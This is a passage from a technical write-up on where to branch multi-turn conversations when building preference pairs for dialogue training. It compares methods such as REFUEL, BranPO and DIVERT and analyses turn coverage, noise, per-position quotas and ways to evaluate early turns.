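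In the same experiment, BranPO with no branches scored 48.5. According to a proof in the paper, this version is identical to GRPO, which scored 50.7. The 2.2-point gap may come from noise or from components the proof leaves out, and it is nearly as large as BranPO's lead over GRPO in the main table.

For very long tasks, going back one step at a time is too slow, so BranPO divides the rollout into segments and branches only at their boundaries. On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, it used four segments and went back up to three times, so it could reach a branch point a quarter of the way through. Agents trained with BranPO completed 93.6% of tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO, which assigns rewards to single steps. Good results therefore don't require an exact branch point, at least when an agent can repair its mistakes by taking another action.

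### Asking a model to pick the turn

Asking a judge model where to branch takes much less compute than running rollouts. In DIVERT, Nakash and colleagues' method for testing customer-service agents, the language model that picks which user message to change answers in about 100 tokens. Writing three alternative messages takes about 330 more, and the agent's text after the branch averages about 3,300.

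An ablation shows where DIVERT's advantage over full conversations came from. Each version had a budget of 12 conversations per task.

| Version | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full, 4 resumed from the chosen message | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with a new user message written to challenge the agent | 15.8 | 80 |
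| The same, using the least similar of three new messages | 16.2 | 81 |

Choosing only the branch point raised the number of failures per token but reduced the number of tasks with a failure. On the airline tasks, a resumed conversation needed about 20% fewer agent tokens, which by itself would raise the rate from 13.6 to about 14.5. Failures appeared in more tasks because of the new user messages.

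The paper states that branching at the points the model chooses changes behavior more than branching at fixed positions, but the ablation has no fixed-position or random control.

DIVERT's branches are also not preference pairs, because the two conversations first differ in a user message. If one customer supplies an insurance number and the other doesn't, different replies may be right, but a DPO pair would treat one as worse. To use the method for DPO, a developer would put the new message in the shared prefix and sample two assistant replies to it. The judge would then choose difficult situations to train on, and the branch turn would be the assistant's reply to the new message.

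### Using uncertainty in dialogue DPO

None of these experiments trained a dialogue model with DPO. ARPO, AEPO, APPO and BranPO are reinforcement-learning methods for agents that use tools, and DIVERT doesn't train anything.

ARPO's rule might work badly in conversation. A customer's message brings in new information, much as a search result does, so entropy may rise after almost every message. A rule that branches on any rise would then branch nearly everywhere. Since the program moves forward through the conversation until its budget is gone, most branches would fall on early turns, whether or not those turns mattered.

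Comparing replies by what they do instead of how they are worded would remove the greeting problem. At each turn, a developer could sample ten replies and have a model group them by action, such as asking for a new card or charging the old one. All eight greetings would fall into one group, so the developer could skip that turn. The developer would then need rollouts only at turns with two or more groups, to estimate the difference $d$ between the groups' success rates. Sampling single replies takes much less compute than running rollouts. But this method could still miss a habitual mistake, since ten samples at turn 3 would contain no request for a new card 35% of the time.

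## What does the choice of branch turn do to early-conversation behavior?

The rule for choosing the branch turn also sets how often each position in a conversation gets training. Under some rules, the opening turns rarely get any, even though they can determine how the rest of the conversation goes.

### What early turns decide

Customers rarely give every detail in their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitates this by cutting test questions into pieces. A maths problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs becomes five short messages, and in the first the user only asks when Jay will be ready. A simulated user reveals at most one piece per message, and the conversation ends when the assistant answers correctly or the user has nothing left to reveal. Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower than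 when the models received the whole question at once. When the pieces arrived together as a list, scores fell by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

The models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then kept building on it. The hotel assistant would do the same if it booked a room for one guest before asking how many were coming. In the programming and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because a correct answer ends the conversation and so a correct first attempt always falls on the final turn.

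A second experiment is better evidence. After the user had revealed everything, one more message restated all the pieces together. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when the same list opened a fresh conversation, and GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5, compared with 84.4. The only difference was the earlier conversation, including the assistant's own premature answers.

Early damage also tends to last in programming conversations. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight successive requests about the same code. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, behavior that had worked before broke. Five of the six models broke the most at turn 2 or 3, and later turns rarely repaired it.

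The opening of a conversation matters less when the parts of a task are independent. Laban and colleagues also had two models translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither did noticeably worse than when it got the whole document at once.

Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that giving models a search tool doesn't remove the effect, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. Training can help. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li et al. (2026) used reinforcement learning, without branched preference pairs, to reward models for holding back when they lacked information,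 and scores rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

DPO can teach the same habit only if the pair branches where the premature answer would come, often at turn 1, and the label reflects how the conversation ends. Branching at the first error can miss such cases if the error finder flags the later turn where the assistant failed to drop a wrong guess.

### Coverage by position

Coverage is the share of training pairs in which a given turn position lies in the trained span. Suppose that every conversation has $H$ turns, that a pair branches at turn $b$ with probability $p_b$, and that the trained span runs for $n$ turns from the branch, or to the end if that comes sooner. Turn $j$ is in the span if the branch came at turn $j$ or up to $n-1$ turns earlier, so its coverage is

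$$c_j = \sum_{b=\max(1,\,j-n+1)}^{j} p_b$$

If every branch turn is equally likely, $p_b = 1/H$ and $c_j = \min(j,n)/H$. Training the branch turn alone gives every position $1/H$. Training the whole suffix gives position $j$ a coverage of $j/H$. The table shows the results for conversations of up to five turns:

| Branching rule and trained span | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
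| Random turn, branch turn alone | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Random turn, two turns | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Random turn, whole suffix | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Last of five turns | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| REFUEL's draw, branch turn alone | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| Four-way tree at every turn, branch turn alone | 0.3% | 1% | 5% | 19% | 75% |

REFUEL's row comes from its experiments with a simulated user. For each pair, the program first draws a conversation length $L$ from 1 to 5 and then a turn from 1 to $L$. It can reach turn $j$ only if the conversation is at least that long, so

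$$P(b=j) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{L=j}^{5}\frac{1}{L}$$

For turn 1 this is $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15)/5$, or about 0.46. The draw is uniform within each conversation but strongly favors early turns overall.

The last row shows the opposite imbalance. A tree that branches four ways at every turn has one group of sibling replies at turn 1 and 256 groups at turn 5. Each group gives the same number of pairs, so only one pair in 341 comes from turn 1, even though the tree branches there.

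Preference pairs that branch at the last turn leave out early turns only if each conversation contributes just its final reply. Anthropic's helpful-harmless data appears to include each chat at several lengths, so early turns are sometimes the last turn of a pair.

Training on the whole suffix favors late turns under any branching rule, because $c_j$ is the total probability of branching at or before turn $j$ and so can't fall as $j$ grows. The opening is trained only by pairs that branch at turn 1, and in those pairs the margin $m$ also includes every later turn. Suppose each of five turns has added 2 to the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is then 0.27, compared with 0.45 if turn 1 were the whole span. The gradient on the opening is 40% weaker because of what the later turns have already learned.

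Even with equal coverage, comparisons at early turns can be noisier. Suppose each exchange from the branch onward adds independent randomness with variance $s^2$ to the final reward. Two rollouts from turn 1 of a five-turn conversation contain five exchanges each, so the difference between their rewards has a variance of $10s^2$, compared with $2s^2$ for rollouts from turn 5. Comparing two openings as precisely as two closing replies therefore takes five times as many pairs.

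### Where REFUEL's gains appear

Gao and colleagues also broke down their simulated-user results by turn. The percentages below are how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's in 500 five-turn conversations. The methods in the first three rows use versions of REFUEL's regression loss.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
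| Last turn, dataset prefixes | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| Random turn, dataset prefixes | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| Last turn, on-policy prefixes | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |

REFUEL and last-turn training with on-policy prefixes differ mainly in where they branch. They tie at turn 1, and REFUEL leads by 4.6 points at turn 3 and 4.8 at turn 4. Each lead is only about one and a half standard errors if the two results are independent. REFUEL's first round led at the same four later turns, so chance is a less likely explanation, though both rounds were probably tested on the same prompts.

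Low coverage can't explain the tie at turn 1, because nearly half of REFUEL's branches fall there. The tie may come from the test, which compares responses at turn 1 before the rest of the conversation happens and so doesn't measure whether an opening question improves turn 3. REFUEL trains the opening for the reward at the end, so some of its lead at turns 3 and 4 may come from better openings. Noise is another possible reason for the tie, since a turn-1 label in a long conversation also reflects everything that happens afterwards. Also, about 44% of REFUEL's turn-1 branches come from one-turn conversations, where REFUEL is the same as last-turn training.

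Among the 8-billion-parameter models, last-turn training on dataset prefixes did best at turn 1 but fell below 50% by turn 4. This fits covariate shift, which can't affect turn 1 because no assistant turn comes before it.

The same experiments show how far the effect of the branch turn depends on the loss. The next table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, from branching at random turns instead of the last turn, with dataset prefixes in both cases:

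| Loss | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.2 | +3.6 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| REFUEL's regression loss | −1.7 | +2.0 | +2.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 |
| RLOO | +7.8 | +5.6 | +5.2 | +5.6 | +5.2 |

With DPO, every difference is small enough to be noise. With the regression loss, random branching helped more the later the turn. With RLOO, it helped at every turn, and most at the first. The evidence that random branching improves particular turns therefore comes only from the regression loss and RLOO, and their results conflict at turn 1.

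### Branching at every turn

In *Conversation Forests*, Savage (2025) tested full branching on medical interviews, using reinforcement learning based on GRPO rather than DPO. The model in training plays a doctor who asks two questions, and a second model plays the patient. GPT-4o then reads the transcript and names a diagnosis, and another instance of GPT-4o scores the diagnosis 1 if it is right and 0.5 if it is partly right.

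The branched version samples four first questions and four second questions after each. The unbranched version samples ten separate conversations. Both produce 20 questions per case, so they generate roughly the same amount of text. Branching tries fewer first questions, but the reward for each is the average of four endings instead of a single one. Savage compares each second question only with its siblings and rescales the rewards separately for first and second questions, but second questions still supply four fifths of the examples.

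| Model | Before training | Unbranched | Branched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 45.4% | 49.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 45.5% | 36.2% | 48.8% |

Scores are the percentage of possible points earned on test cases. The 12.6-point gap between branched and unbranched training for Ministral exaggerates the benefit of branching, because unbranched training made that model much worse. Compared with the untrained models, branching raised the score by 4.1 points for Llama and 3.3 for Ministral.

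The branched Llama model also asked broader questions. Three medical providers rated the questions in 100 test conversations from 1 (the answer takes several sentences) to 5 (the answer is yes or no). The average rating was 2.7 with branching and 3.1 without (p = 0.04). The branched model used the phrase "have you noticed any other" nine times and "what is the duration of" eight times, while the other model used them three and twelve times, respectively.

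Savage suggests that branching lets the model learn that open questions bring out more information. This is plausible, because a broad question's benefit lies in the patient's reply. But the reported averages don't separate first from second questions, so they don't show that the opening question became broader. With only two questions per conversation, an early mistake also has little chance to affect later turns. Longer trees quickly require much more computation, since the number of paths multiplies at every turn.

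### Does late-turn training change the opening?

There is little evidence on how often drift from late-turn training harms the opening. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 slightly preferred the untrained model's openings to those of three versions trained with RLOO on the last turn, which won 48.4%, 48.4% and 46.2% of comparisons at turn 1. The version that branched at random turns won 56.2%. The last-turn versions did no better than the untrained model at any later turn either, so the damage wasn't specific to the opening.

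The other two losses showed no harm at turn 1, where last-turn training won between 51.2% and 56.8% of the time with DPO and between 51.6% and 60.0% with the regression loss. Why the opening improved depends on how long the training conversations were. If they varied from one to five turns, some pairs trained the opening directly. If they all had several turns, the opening got no direct signal and improved through drift.

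*Found in Conversation* (2026) trains models to handle questions that arrive in pieces and recovers 75% to 100% of the performance they lose in that setting. On the smallest model, the training lowered scores on questions that arrive in one message, which are in effect opening turns. The paper suggests that this model had less spare capacity to absorb the new behavior. The training wasn't DPO on late turns, but it is a related case in which training for one kind of context changed behavior in another.

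A clean test would train only on the late turns of long conversations and then score the opening turns. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* comes closest to that training setup, because the first three coach turns never branch and up to 27 of the 30 possible pairs in each tree come from turn 6. But its tests also leave out the opening turns, so a coach that had become colder at the start would score just as well, even though the instructions behind its initial training data reserve the early turns for building rapport.

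Each round of DPO also uses the previous round's coach as its reference model, so small changes can add up. If each round made a typical opening 10% less likely, twelve rounds would leave it with 28% of its original probability.

### Quotas by position

A developer can keep the opening from being neglected by fixing in advance how many pairs branch at each turn. If the loss covers only the branch turn, each turn's coverage equals its quota. If the loss covers the branch turn and every turn after it, quotas of 40% for turn 1 and 15% for each of the other four turns give coverages of 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100% for turns 1 through 5.

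By the noise calculation, comparing replies equally precisely at every position requires pairs at turns 1 to 5 in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1, or 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%. REFUEL's draw favors early turns even more. But a pair at turn 1 needs ten new assistant turns, while a pair at turn 5 needs two. To minimize the total squared error for a fixed number of new turns, the quotas should be proportional to $\sqrt{\text{variance}/\text{new turns per pair}}$. Under this model, both quantities grow at the same rate with the number of remaining exchanges, so the quotas are equal. Branching uniformly is therefore a sensible default, and a larger quota for turn 1 makes sense if the opening matters more than other turns.

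The quotas should apply to the pairs that remain after filtering. If bookings succeed half the time from turn 1 but the outcome is 95% certain by turn 5, then 200 attempts at each turn, with one rollout per reply, would leave about 100 decisive pairs at turn 1 and 19 at turn 5.

A quota can also fill up with useless pairs. In four of the six tasks that Laban and colleagues used, the models usually attempted a full answer at the first turn. Two samples from such a model would usually both be premature answers, and such a pair can't teach it to ask questions. The developer needs to draw more samples per opening, or add a temporary instruction to ask questions and leave it out of the training prompt.

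Error-based branching can be combined with a quota for early turns. SDPO's branches fall mostly on early turns, but that may reflect the kinds of social tasks in its data. In a customer-service dataset where most visible errors come late, a developer could reserve a fifth of the pairs for random branches at turns 1 and 2.

### An anchor on early turns

When there are too few pairs to train the opening, a developer may at least want to keep it as it was. The reference model in the DPO loss doesn't do this, because its terms for the shared turns cancel. A separate penalty can:

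$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchored}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{t<b}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_t, a_{t,<i})\ \Big\|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t, a_{t,<i})\Big)$$

The anchor penalty measures how far the trained model's prediction for each token of the shared turns has moved from the reference model's. Unlike an imitation term, it preserves the reference model's whole range of replies, including any flaws, so it suits cases where that model's openings were already good.

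In the toy model with one shared parameter $\theta$, the anchor limits the change at turn 1 but also limits how much the assistant learns at turn 3. The assistant starts out asking a question 50% of the time at turn 1 and 27% at turn 3. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the preferred response in a pair asks a question at turn 3. DPO pushes $\theta$ up with a force of $\sigma(-\theta)$, and the anchor at turn 1 pushes it back with a force of $\lambda(\sigma(\theta)-\tfrac12)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the forces balance when the assistant asks 75% of the time at turn 1 and 52% at turn 3. With $\lambda = 4$, they balance at 60% and 36%. Without the anchor, both rates would keep rising towards 100%.

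A stronger anchor thus protects the opening but weakens what the model learns from the pair. If the model had separate parameters for the two turns, the anchor would not interfere with that learning. Real networks lie between these extremes, so the right $\lambda$ has to be found by experiment. The idea of using an anchor is inferred from the drift formula, and none of the dialogue experiments above tried it.

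### Checking each position separately

To measure how far each position has moved, a developer can sample a few hundred conversations from the reference model before training. After training, they can compute the log-ratio of every assistant turn and average by position. An average of −0.1 at turn 1 and −3 at turn 4 would mean that turn 1 has hardly changed and turn 4 has changed a lot.

A larger shift from the reference model doesn't necessarily mean a worse model, so quality has to be measured separately. In the tests by Gao and colleagues with fixed questions from UltraInteract, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model was 121.7 for last-turn training on dataset prefixes and 61.3 for random branching on the same kind of prefixes. Yet only the random-branching model ended up worse than before training.

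Researchers can score quality by turn in two ways. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior, gives each model a real conversation up to a given user message and has it write only the next reply. Every model gets the same history, so a bad reply at turn 1 can't affect its score at turn 4. Gao and colleagues instead let the model hold the whole conversation. This shows what a customer would experience, but each turn's score also reflects the effects of earlier turns.

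An average over the whole conversation can hide large differences between early and later turns. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on EUDAIMONIA's opening turns but 11th and 14th on continued conversations. In the REFUEL test, Llama 3.1 70B beat the starting model in 70.4% of comparisons at turn 1 and 53.0% at turn 4.

A model whose score drops less over a conversation can still be the weaker model. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points between the opening request and the second follow-up, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost 6.1. But GPT-5.4-mini started at 57.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 74.7%. The judge also isn't shown the tool results from earlier requests, which may distort scores on follow-ups. A developer comparing scores at each turn before and after DPO should therefore keep what the judge is shown consistent and look at the scores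 as well as the decline.

The developer can test whether training made the opening more useful for the rest of the conversation. The trained model continues one set of conversations from its own first turn and another from the reference model's first turn, with the same customers and first messages. If bookings succeed more often after the trained model's opening, the change at turn 1 helped, even if a judge who read only the first replies saw no difference. The developer can also sort the openings into the response types that Laban and colleagues used, such as a clarifying question or a full answer attempt, and see whether training changed how often each type appears.

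These checks need large samples. With 500 conversations, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. For a 53% win rate to be two standard errors above 50%, each position needs about 1,100 conversations.
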